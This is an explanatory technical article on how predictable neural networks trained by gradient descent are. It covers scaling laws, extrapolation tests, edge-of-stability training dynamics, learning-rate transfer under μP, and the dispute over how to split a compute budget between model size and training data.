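# How predictable are neural networks trained by gradient descent? Evidence from language, vision, speech, games and control

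## What is being predicted and how a prediction is tested

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as a passage of text, a photograph, a sound recording or a position on a game board, and computes an output that depends on the weights. Developers choose the form of the function, the training data and a score to optimise, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the weights in small steps. In nearly all modern systems for language, vision, speech, games and robotics, that procedure is a version of gradient descent. Because developers specify the procedure and not the behaviour, they learn much of what a network does only by running it. How much they could have predicted beforehand depends heavily on the behaviour.

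### Gradient descent

Write θ for all the weights together and L(θ) for the loss, a number measuring how far the network's outputs are from the training targets. The gradient ∇L(θ) is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone went up a little. A training step moves every weight against its slope:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here t counts the steps and η is the learning rate, a small positive number. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, meaning a setting that the developer chooses and the network does not learn. Take a toy network with a single weight w and the loss (w − 3)². At w = 0 the loss is 9 and the slope is −6, so with η = 0.1 the first step takes w to 0.6, where the loss is 5.76. The next step takes w to 1.08, and further steps bring it closer to 3. Training a large language model applies the same rule to billions of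 weights and estimates the slopes at each step from a small random batch of data. When the score is a reward to be increased, the sign in the rule flips so that the weights move in the direction that raises it.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a deep learning system into an architecture, a dataset, an objective and a learning rule, which includes the random starting weights. They stress that a researcher with access to the run can observe all of these parts and record every weight and gradient at every step. They argue that prediction is still hard because the parts interact in nonlinear ways across an enormous number of dimensions, and because nobody has a simple description of the data.

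The objective is what differs most visibly from one field to another.

| Domain | Task | What training optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Continue a text | Loss: minus the log of the probability on the word that came next |
| Vision | Label an image | Loss: minus the log of the probability on the correct label |
| Vision | Generate an image | Loss: error in predicting the next piece of an image, or in removing added noise |
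| Speech | Transcribe a recording | Loss: minus the log of the probability on the correct transcript |
| Games | Choose moves | Reward: points or wins |
| Robotics | Choose movements | Loss: distance from a demonstrator's actions; or reward: success at the task |

Some systems are trained in stages that belong to different rows. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI first trained its language model GPT-4 to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), then trained it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from people's judgements of its answers. A forecast of next-token loss applies only to the first stage. On multiple-choice exams, the model did about equally well before and after the second stage.

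### Four targets

The easiest quantity to predict is average loss on a large set of new data that resembles the training data. For a language model, a loss of 2.7 nats (natural-log units) means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the network gave to the correct tokens was about 7%. The average covers so many tokens that luck on any one of them hardly affects it.

Unlike loss, a task score measures performance on one specific task, such as the share of bar exam questions a model gets right or the share of programming problems it solves. The score tends to improve as loss falls. But loss is an average over all the test data, and the task may make up a tiny fraction of that data, so the score can change a lot without a noticeable change in loss.

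A prediction can also be about behaviour under new conditions, such as when a speech recogniser is used on an accent that was rare in its training recordings, or a robot trained in one kitchen has to work in another. Researchers call a difference between the inputs in training and those in use a distribution shift. A curve fitted to results on the old inputs cannot predict results on the new ones without an assumption about how the two are related.

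Predictions about the rate of rare failures are even harder to test, because they require so many trials. A fault that appears once in 100,000 uses lowers average accuracy by only a thousandth of a percentage point. A tester needs about 300,000 independent trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it once, and 10,000 trials without a failure show only that the rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000. These figures also assume that the trials are independent samples of real use, which is optimistic because users do not choose their inputs from the tester's list. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly notes that tests can generally establish that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one.

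### Scaling laws

For average loss there is a well-developed tool, the scaling law. This is a fitted formula relating performance to the size of the network, the amount of data or the compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. In its compute form it reads

L = E + A·C^(−a)

where C is compute and E, A and a are constants that researchers estimate from finished runs. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, call E the irreducible loss and the other term the reducible loss. Their reading is that E estimates the randomness in the data itself. More than one word can sensibly follow "she opened the", so even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero. That reading assumes that an infinitely large network with unlimited data would match the data exactly, which nobody can check directly.

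The exponent a determines how quickly the reducible loss falls as compute increases. If a = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), which is 0.891, a cut of about 11% from any starting point. A second tenfold increase cuts what is left by another 11%, for a total cut of 21% at a hundred times the compute. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or roughly a million times. On a graph with logarithmic axes, L − E against C is a straight line of slope −a, and when people call the loss predictable, they mean that this line is straight.

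Most of the published exponents near 0.05, however, come from fits that leave out E, the irreducible loss, so the 11% reduction applies to the whole loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) collects compute exponents from earlier work. For one much-cited set of DeepMind runs from 2022, the exponent is 0.05 without an irreducible term and 0.154 with one. For GPT-4, the exponents are 0.067 and 0.120, read off a published graph. At 0.154, ten times the compute removes 30% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 90 times the compute, compared with a million times at 0.05. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn that leaving out the irreducible loss can easily make an exponent too small by more than a factor of two.

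An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose the true law has E = 1.7, a reducible loss of 1.0 at the starting budget and a = 0.15. The loss starts at 2.70 and falls to 2.41 with ten times the compute. A law with no floor and an exponent of 0.05, starting from the same 2.70, also gives 2.41, so hardly any measurement over this range would separate the two. At ten thousand times the starting compute, the true loss is 1.95, but the floorless law gives 1.70. With another factor of ten, the floorless law predicts a loss well below 1.7, the floor that no network can pass.

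Compute is also not a single ingredient. A developer with a fixed budget can train a large network on little data or a smaller one on more. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the source of the DeepMind runs just mentioned, therefore fits the loss to two quantities at once, the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Training compute is close to 6·N·D operations, so the formula gives the best split between N and D for any compute budget. For the compute used to train Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, it gives a best size of 40 billion weights. The formula is usually called Chinchilla, after a model that DeepMind built based on this analysis.

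These formulas summarise measurements. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes the scaling law as a local empirical model and not a universal theorem, because different experimental regimes have different slopes. Only further training runs can show whether a particular slope continues past the last measured point.

### Fitting and forecasting

A formula with three free constants will fit a dozen points on a smooth curve quite closely, whether or not the formula is right. A good fit to finished runs therefore shows only that the formula describes them compactly. Predictability concerns runs that were not used to fit the formula, so researchers test it by extrapolation. They fit the formula to small runs and compare its predictions with the results of larger ones.

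In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) show that the curve that best fits existing results may not best predict results at larger scale. They trained an image network on growing amounts of data and measured its error at recognising objects after seeing ten labelled examples of each kind. Using results from up to 500 million training images, they drew five power-law curves, each with a floor, with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40. All five nearly overlapped across these results, and the curve with exponent 0.24 fitted best. But the curve with exponent 0.40 best predicted the results from between one and two billion images. The difference matters when planning a larger run, because a tenfold increase in data removes 42% of the error above the floor if the exponent is 0.24, and 60% if it is 0.40.

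The Chinchilla formula has a similar weakness. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula's errors on held-out language models grew as the gap in compute between those models and the fitted runs widened. The formula can work well for its original purpose, dividing a compute budget between model size and training data, and still give mediocre predictions of the loss at a much larger budget.

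An extrapolation test can still succeed through luck or selection if the larger runs already exist, because a researcher can try several formulas and publish the one that worked. Making the prediction before the result exists avoids this problem. Shortly after GPT-4's main training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's internal code by fitting a power law plus an irreducible term to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The fit used no partial results from the main run, and the prediction was accurate.

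Before training ended, OpenAI also registered predictions for a task score, the rate at which GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python programming exercises. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty for smaller models and extrapolated the success rate on each group from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Most of the predictions were accurate, with GPT-4 falling short mainly on the easiest group. But OpenAI had set aside the 15 hardest problems, and the method works only where small models succeed often enough to estimate a success rate. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) pose the remaining problem of predicting whether the next generation of models will beat random guessing on a task where current models do not.

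### An early statement of the contrast

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known statement of the idea that such networks are predictable in one respect and surprising in others. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, they argued that loss on a broad range of text falls smoothly with scale, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. They added that nobody can list in advance the inputs people will supply or the outputs the model will produce. They compared this to weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than a given day.

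Their main example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model trained in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of sums right, the 13-billion-weight version got 8%, and the 175-billion-weight version got 80%. Gopher, another language model, showed a similar jump on a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%. Every version with fewer than 6 billion weights scored under 30%, and the full-size version scored 60%.

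Ganguli and colleagues give AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, as an example of open-ended inputs, because players found ways to make it discuss any subject they liked. They also ran an experiment in which they gave language models short descriptions of criminal defendants and asked whether each would reoffend. Nobody had designed the models for this task, and Ganguli and colleagues think nobody should use them for it. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool. When the descriptions included race, the model's false predictions of reoffending were skewed against Black defendants even more than those of COMPAS.

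This evidence establishes less surprise than the paper's title suggests, at least for abilities. The jumps in addition and exam scores are patterns in finished models, plotted at a handful of sizes, and no one had made a forecast that then failed. The curves do show the important result that a smooth loss curve alone is not enough to predict a task score. But some other measurement on the small models might have given warning, and that possibility is central to the later dispute over emergent abilities (abilities near chance in small models that rise sharply in larger ones). Not all the harmful properties are unpredictable, either. In the same paper, the toxicity of generated text rises smoothly with model size. The argument about open-ended inputs, that a developer cannot test those nobody has thought of, has held up better because it does not depend on the shape of any curve.

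### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on all four targets comes from several kinds of study with different strengths. Mathematical theory can explain why a regularity holds and where it should break, but only for networks that satisfy its assumptions, and Simon and colleagues note that current work mostly addresses average behaviour rather than worst cases. Controlled experiments, which vary size or data and hold the rest of the training recipe fixed, are well suited to testing extrapolation, although cost keeps most of them far below the scale of commercial systems. Repeating a run with a new random seed, the number that fixes its starting weights and data order, shows how much of an outcome is chance. Records of released models cover the full-size systems people actually use, but the recipes differ in many ways at once and companies choose what to publish. Stress tests can prove that a failure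 exists, but they give little indication of how often it will occur in ordinary use, because the tester went looking for it. Fine-tuning experiments, which train a finished model further on a small chosen dataset, can show that a narrow change in training causes a broad change in behaviour, though often no developer would use such a dataset on purpose. Only deployed systems face real users and roads, but investigators usually control nothing in those settings and often don't know how many hours of operation passed without incident for each one reported.

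## Mathematical theory and what it can derive before training

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from smaller models it had already trained. With a complete theory, one could predict some property of the finished network from the architecture, data and training settings alone, and identify the conditions under which the prediction should fail.

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of this kind is forming. They call it "learning mechanics", by analogy with the parts of physics that describe a gas by its pressure and temperature rather than by its individual molecules. They acknowledge that developers still find most of their methods by trial and error and that theory plays little role in everyday practice.

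### Five lines of evidence

Some of the evidence comes from networks simple enough to solve mathematically. Without its nonlinear steps, a network is a chain of matrix multiplications. Training still changes the weights in a nonlinear way, but the equations have exact solutions for suitable starting weights and data. In these solutions, the network learns stronger correlations between input and output before weaker ones. Theorists can also keep the nonlinear steps and treat the output as a linear function of the weights near their starting values, which lets them calculate the average test error from the statistics of the data. But this approximation leaves out the new internal features that real networks form during training, so the calculations often overstate how much data a real network needs.

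As further evidence, Simon and colleagues note that very large networks can be easier to analyse than small ones. If each layer has infinitely many neurons, a theorist can track the distribution of neurons rather than each neuron. The neurons in such a network either barely change during training (the "lazy" regime) or develop features suited to the data (the "rich" regime), depending on the scale of the output layer.

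The other three lines are regularities in ordinary networks: simple empirical laws such as scaling laws, rules for how hyperparameters trade off against each other, and similarities between networks with different architectures and training data. One such trade-off is that doubling both the learning rate and the batch size while halving the number of steps often leaves the path of plain gradient descent nearly unchanged.

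This evidence is uneven. The solvable models are theory in the strict sense, but they differ greatly from the networks people use. Scaling laws do hold in those networks, but they remain empirical facts until someone derives them from theory. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no framework can yet predict the exponents of scaling laws in advance across realistic settings, and they regard such a prediction as a decisive test.

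Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. They respond to the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory by arguing that successful deep learning is recent, that experiments are now quick, and that major sciences took decades too. They respond to the complaint that language models are too complicated by arguing that theories of single components are already useful. Some critics want a theory of data instead of a theory of networks, but Simon and colleagues think the field needs both. Others expect AI to work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues doubt that AI working alone will do this suddenly, and add that people who oversee AI will want a theory they can read. Their doubt is a forecast about AI progress, and none of the five lines of evidence bears on it.

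### The edge of stability

One number that theory does supply in advance concerns curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes. The toy loss (w − 3)² has a curvature of 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, so the weight closes in on 3. With a learning rate of 1.1 the multiplier is −1.2. The weight jumps from 0 to 6.6, then to −1.32, and lands further from 3 each time. On any quadratic loss with curvature a, a step multiplies the distance by 1 − ηa, and training diverges when this multiplier falls below −1, which happens when

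a > 2/η

The loss of a real network has a different curvature in each direction through the space of weights. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The textbook advice is to pick a learning rate η small enough that the sharpness stays below 2/η.

In practice, the sharpness rises to the threshold of 2/η, as Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They trained a small network on 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled images, with η = 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. Once the sharpness reached 200, the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, more widely at each step, as the quadratic formula predicts, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. But training did not diverge, and the loss kept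 falling unevenly while the sharpness hovered at or just above the threshold. In another run, Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through, and the sharpness rose again until it reached the new threshold of 300.

For this kind of training, anyone who knows the learning rate η can therefore predict a network's approximate sharpness before training it. The threshold depends on the optimiser. With the common form of momentum, which carries over a fraction β of the previous step, it is (2 + 2β)/η, or 380 for β = 0.9 and η = 0.01. For Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) gives a threshold of about 38/η, where the curvature is adjusted for those step sizes.

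Theorists can partly explain why training does not diverge. According to Simon and colleagues, later work looked beyond the quadratic approximation and found that the swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) turns this into equations that average out the swings and accurately predict the long-run path of the weights. However, solving these equations is feasible only for small networks on small datasets, and the predictions get worse at large learning rates. Theorists still cannot explain why the sharpness of realistic networks rises in the first place.

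Cohen and colleagues used all the training data at every step, which developers almost never do. With small random batches, the sharpness does not settle at 2/η, so the edge needs a broader definition. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of language models with 43 million to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint they built a quadratic approximation of the loss and simulated training on it at a range of learning rates. They first corrected for directions in which the loss curves downwards, because these make training on a quadratic approximation diverge at any learning rate. At many checkpoints, the simulated training diverged at a learning rate close to the one in use.

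The pattern disappeared late in training, once the learning rate had fallen far enough, and when batches were small. It also failed at a learning rate far above the best one, where training continued even though training on the approximation would have been stable only up to about a tenth of that rate, and the final loss was worse. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, disagree about small batches. They varied both batch size and learning rate, and conclude that small-batch training also runs at an edge, one created by the noise in the batches. Both groups find the edge with large batches.

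Meterez and colleagues also measured how long a quadratic approximation of the loss stays accurate during training. They trained a language model with 150 million weights and, at every tenth of the run, continued training on the approximation in place of the true loss. With batches of 64 sequences, an approximation made halfway through the run diverged from the real fall in loss almost immediately. One made at the 80% mark stayed within 10% of the real fall for another 5.2% of the run, and one made at the 90% mark did so for another 8.4%. The method is useful for studying optimisers, but it forecasts only a short stretch of training and starts from a partly trained network.

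### Settings that transfer from small networks to large ones

Theory has been more directly useful in practice for choosing the learning rate. Searching for the best value on a very large network takes too much compute, and the best value for a small network is usually wrong for a large one because of how a neuron adds up its inputs.

Suppose a neuron receives n signals, where n is the width of the layer before it, and multiplies each by a weight. At the start the weights are random, so the products partly cancel and their sum grows only like √n. Starting weights of typical size 1/√n therefore keep the sum steady as the network widens. During training, the gradient moves the weights in a coordinated direction, so the effects of these changes add up. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η per step, so the sum can shift by about n × η. To keep that shift the same at every width,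 η must be proportional to 1/n.

These are the hidden-layer rules of the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, as *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) states them. A further rule shrinks the output layer so that a very wide network stays in the rich regime, where it keeps learning features. If a search at width 256 finds that 0.008 is the best learning rate for the hidden layers, the hidden-layer rules give 0.0005 at width 4,096, which is 16 times wider. The theory gives only the ratio between the two rates, so developers must still find the 0.008 by experiment.

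Simon and colleagues show results for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. As width grows, the best base learning rate hardly changes under μP but falls under the standard rules. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that, for networks without nonlinear steps, the best rate under μP converges to a nonzero constant as width grows.

A proof about infinite width does not establish that the best learning rate stabilizes at widths people can test in practice. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) makes this point and identifies longer training as a major remaining challenge, since larger networks usually also train for longer. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), transfer works mainly early in training, and extending it requires adjusting weight decay,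 which steadily pulls weights towards zero. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports disagreement over whether settings transfer between networks of different depth. It also describes a large evaluation that cast doubt on μP's assumption about how weight changes align with incoming signals, and found a different scaling rule that did no worse. μP is best treated as a good first guess that a developer checks at two or three network sizes.

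Transfer matters for forecasting because a scaling law fitted to badly tuned runs reflects the effects of tuning as well as size. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the exponent for network size was about 0.5 in small transformers under μP and about 0.35 under the standard rules. They call this evidence preliminary, and the two sets of runs differed in batch size and context length. If the difference is real, the exponent does not depend on the data alone.

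### Deriving exponents from the statistics of language

Most theories of scaling laws do start from the data. Language is full of power laws, the best known being Zipf's law, under which a few words are very common and a long tail of words are rare. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, show how a tail like this can produce a scaling law. Suppose a task consists of many separate patterns, and the k-th most common has a frequency proportional to k^(−α), with α above 1. A training set of D examples will include most patterns with a frequency above about 1/D, which means those up to rank D^(1/α). The remaining error is the total frequency of the patterns beyond that rank, and it shrinks as

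D^(−(α−1)/α)

With α = 1.5 the exponent is 1/3, and with α = 1.1 it is only 0.09. This is difficult to apply to a real corpus because α depends on what one counts as a pattern. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) avoids that difficulty with a toy model that predicts each token from the previous one alone, so the relevant frequencies are those of the tokens themselves. The paper derives how the error depends on the model's width, and its curves closely match experiments on two collections of English text.

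*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) goes further and predicts scaling exponents for actual transformers from two measurable properties of a text. First, the uncertainty about the next token given the n previous tokens, H(n), falls towards its limit as n^(−γ). Second, the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them as n^(−β).

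The derivation then takes three steps.

1. A training set of P tokens gives noisy estimates of these links, with noise of about P^(−1/2). A network can detect a link at distance n only if n^(−β) is larger than the noise.
2. The longest usable distance is therefore proportional to P^(1/(2β)). More data lets the network make use of more distant text.
3. If the network quickly learns everything within that distance, the reducible loss is the uncertainty due to the text beyond it. Substituting the distance into n^(−γ) gives a reducible loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

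The predicted exponent is γ/(2β), with no free parameters. For TinyStories, which contains short children's stories written by language models, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives 0.185 ± 0.013. For WikiText, which contains Wikipedia articles, they measured γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94, which gives 0.141 ± 0.025. They then trained transformers from scratch on increasing amounts of each text, and the loss fell at rates consistent with both predictions. At these exponents, ten times as much data removes 35% of the reducible loss on TinyStories and 28% on WikiText.

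This is the closest anyone has come to passing the test that Simon and colleagues set, but the prediction still depends partly on trained networks. Nobody can count how often every long passage of text occurs, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of networks they had already trained. Several architectures gave consistent values, which supports their view that γ is a property of the text. The longest usable distance in their experiments was also only a few tens of tokens, while current systems can take in more than 100,000. On WikiText, the links between tokens follow one power law at short distances and another at longer ones, and the prediction uses only the short-distance value.

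### Scaling laws without power laws in the data

Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences that contain no power laws. They generated a random graph of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 links, then produced the sequences by walking from point to point, following a random link at each step. The transformers' loss in predicting the next point still fell as a power law, with an average exponent of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for the amount of data. An exponential curve fitted much worse.

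A power law in the loss therefore does not require a power law in the data. Cagnetta and colleagues could still be right about language, because a power law in the loss can have more than one cause. But the experiment counts against any theory in which the data alone set the exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues calculate that counting how often each point follows each other point would give an exponent of 1 for data, so the transformer improved more slowly with added data than counting would have on the same sequences.

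They then trained two-layer transformers on text increasingly close to real language, starting with text generated from word-pair frequencies, then text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers, and finally real web text. The exponent for network size was 0.98 for the word-pair text, 0.55 and 0.50 for the transformer-generated texts, and about 0.5 for the web text. The exponent for data stayed close to 0.5 throughout.

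### The universality hypothesis

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that the exponents of current language models are fixed and that only the coefficients in front of them change with the data and architecture. Their formula is

L = L₀ + c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ

where L₀ is the irreducible loss, τ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, m is the width and ℓ is the number of layers. They give each term its own mechanism. The exponent of 1/3 comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities: as the correct predictions become more concentrated on a few tokens, the gradients shrink in a way that slows learning to this rate. The width term arises because a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another. The depth term arises because many layers do similar work, and their errors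 average out.

The familiar scaling laws follow from this. The number of weights N is proportional to m²ℓ, and at the best shape the width m and depth ℓ grow together, so the width and depth terms both shrink as N^(−1/3). If every step uses new data, the loss also falls roughly as D^(−1/3), where D is the amount of data. When compute C is split optimally between model size and data, N and D each grow as the square root of C, so the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6), or by 32% for each tenfold increase in compute.

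For four models from Pythia, an openly released family, Liu and Gore let the time exponent vary freely and found values between 0.31 and 0.37. They also cite data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37, from two analyses of the Chinchilla runs, as close to 1/3. Calling both close is generous, since ten times the data removes 48% of the reducible loss at 0.28 and 57% at 0.37. The evidence for the width and depth terms is weaker because Pythia covers a limited range of sizes. Liu and Gore present the whole hypothesis as plausible but not yet fully verified. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) argues instead that exponents are not necessarily universal and can depend on how developers prepare the data and on whether the network learns features.

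The results of Barkeshli and colleagues look like a counterexample to Liu and Gore's view, since the exponent for network size halved as the data came to resemble language. A possible reply is that Liu and Gore's mechanisms require text in which the next token is fairly predictable, and the word-pair text is much less predictable than real language. Liu and Gore similarly suggest that exponents may depend on the data early in training, when a network spreads its probability over many tokens, and approach 1/3 later, when its predictions become more concentrated. This would reconcile their view with that of Cagnetta and colleagues.

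### A measurement that would separate the theories

One could decide between the two views by training one architecture on several texts with widely different values of γ/(2β), over a much larger range of data than Cagnetta and colleagues used. If language statistics set the exponents, the slopes should differ from text to text and match the predictions. If the exponents are universal, every slope should approach 1/3 and only the heights of the curves should differ. If both views are right at different stages, each curve should start at the slope predicted for its text and later bend towards 1/3.

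TinyStories and WikiText are a poor pair for this purpose. Their predicted exponents differ by 0.044, with a combined standard error of about 0.028, which is only weak evidence that the two texts have different exponents. Both predictions are far from 1/3, but that comparison is also flawed, because Cagnetta and colleagues read the slope from the loss itself, while Liu and Gore first subtract a fitted irreducible loss, and this choice alone can change an exponent substantially. A fair test would treat the irreducible loss the same way for every text. It would also repeat the runs with a second architecture and under both μP and the standard rules, to see whether the slope depends on the text or on the training recipe.

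### Averages and individual outputs

Even a theory that passed this test would predict only an average. Simon and colleagues largely accept the objection that people care about a model's high-level behaviour, which a theory of weights and losses is too fine-grained to describe. They compare their theory to physics, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They place their own theory furthest from psychology.

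A network's mean loss does not determine its loss on individual tokens. Suppose a theory predicted the mean loss on a million test tokens to within 0.001 nats, far better than any theory can today. That error would total 1,000 nats over the whole test. When the probability of a correct token drops from near certainty to 1%, the loss on that token rises by 4.6 nats, so more than 200 confident, correct predictions could become serious errors while the mean stayed within 0.001 nats of the prediction. Even an exact prediction of the mean would not identify which tokens the network gets wrong, because a lower loss on one token can offset a higher loss on another.

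## Scaling experiments on loss in language, vision and speech

Theorists cannot yet derive the exponent of a scaling law for a realistic network, but researchers with enough computing power can measure it. They have done so in language, vision and speech, and in nearly every case the loss falls smoothly as networks are scaled up. The constants in the fitted curves have been less reliable. Developers built language models several times too large for the compute they had, partly because one fitted exponent was misleading.

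### A first survey of four fields

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu studied translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They took subsets of each training set, starting with about a thousandth of the data and roughly doubling the size each time. For each subset, they searched for the network that made the fewest errors on held-out examples. The work took about 50 years of processor time.

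In every field the error of the best network fell as a power of the amount of data m:

error ∝ m^(−b)

The exponent b was 0.066 for predicting the next word, 0.13 for translating German into English, 0.30 for transcribing speech and 0.31 for labelling photographs. Doubling the data therefore cuts transcription errors by 19% but the word-prediction loss by only 4.5%. Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1. Changing the architecture moved a curve up or down but hardly altered its slope. Two quite different architectures for word prediction had exponents within 1% of each other, and so did two architectures for speech.

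The power law did not hold for very small training sets. With fewer than about 25 photographs of each kind of object, the image networks did little better than guessing among the 1,000 labels, so a developer experimenting at that scale would have found no trend to extrapolate. Hestness and colleagues also expected improvement to level off with enough data, because some examples are ambiguous or mislabelled, but none of their real tasks reached that point.

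On the largest subsets, results tended to drift above the line. The team took this as a sign of poor hyperparameters and tuned further, which usually closed much of the gap. This was sensible, but it makes the straightness of the line a little less impressive, because the team did extra tuning only when points fell above it.

### One architecture for text, images and video

Three years later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, mainly studied transformers trained on web pages. Their networks had between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, and their datasets between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They measured how loss fell with size, data and compute, each when the others were plentiful, and found exponents of 0.076 for size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. These fits include no irreducible loss, so doubling the number of weights cuts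 the whole loss by about 5%. The shape of the network mattered little, and one with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

Henighan and colleagues then trained nearly the same kind of network on images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems. In each domain, a power law plus a floor fitted the loss. They could not estimate a meaningful floor for language, even from the largest models available, but they could for images. For photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, networks with a billion weights came within a few nats per image of the fitted floor, so they may have predicted these images almost as well as any model could.

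When the same photographs were used at higher resolution, the exponent for compute fell from 0.19 at 8 by 8 pixels to 0.16 at 16 by 16 and 0.10 at 32 by 32. Vision therefore has no single exponent, because the slope depends on how the researcher encodes the pictures. The loss on individual images fell with network size in much the same way as the mean loss. Power laws have also appeared in newer image generators. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024), which describes a model that builds a picture from coarse to fine, reports them for the loss and for the share of image tokens the model gets wrong.

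### How to divide a compute budget

Kaplan and colleagues also found from their curves that the best number of weights grows as compute to the power 0.73. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the network about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times the data. Henighan and colleagues found similar exponents, around 0.7, in their other domains.

The reason for this advice is that larger networks learn more from each token, so they need fewer tokens and fewer steps to reach a given loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that loss falls faster with data than with size, so the exponents alone seem to favour adding data. Developers accepted the argument for larger networks, and it influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

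*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reached a different answer. DeepMind trained more than 400 language models with up to 16 billion weights and estimated the best split in three ways:

1. Train each size for four different lengths, then pick the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute.
2. Fix nine compute budgets, train several sizes at each, and find the bottom of the valley when loss is plotted against size.
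3. Fit the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to all the final losses and calculate the best split from it.

In three estimates, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Model size and data should therefore grow at about the same rate as compute increases.

The two recommendations differ widely at large budgets. With the compute used for Gopher, 5.76 × 10^23 operations, Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives roughly 800 billion weights and 120 billion tokens. DeepMind predicted that the best model for this budget would be about a quarter the size of Gopher, which has 280 billion weights. To test this, it trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including by more than 7 points on a broad multiple-choice exam. The test extrapolated to nearly 200 times the largest budget in the second method. It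 showed that 70 billion weights was a better choice than 280 billion, though a single model cannot show that 70 billion was the best.

### Where the disagreement came from

DeepMind attributed the discrepancy with Kaplan and colleagues' results to the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, which lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every network and measured losses partway through, while the rate was still high. A run whose schedule ended at that point would have reached a lower loss, so their method made short training look worse than it was.

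That explanation, though plausible, turned out to account for very little of the disagreement. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the older result and then changed one part of the method at a time, in more than 900 runs on networks with 5 million to 901 million weights. On one collection of web text, their reproduction gave an exponent of 0.84 for the best network size. Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.88, which a correction for batch size lowered to 0.73. Three changes to the method removed the disagreement.

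| Change to the method | Exponent for best size afterwards |
|---|---|
| None: Kaplan and colleagues' method | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the network's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small networks | 0.60 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and one optimiser setting for each size | 0.50 |

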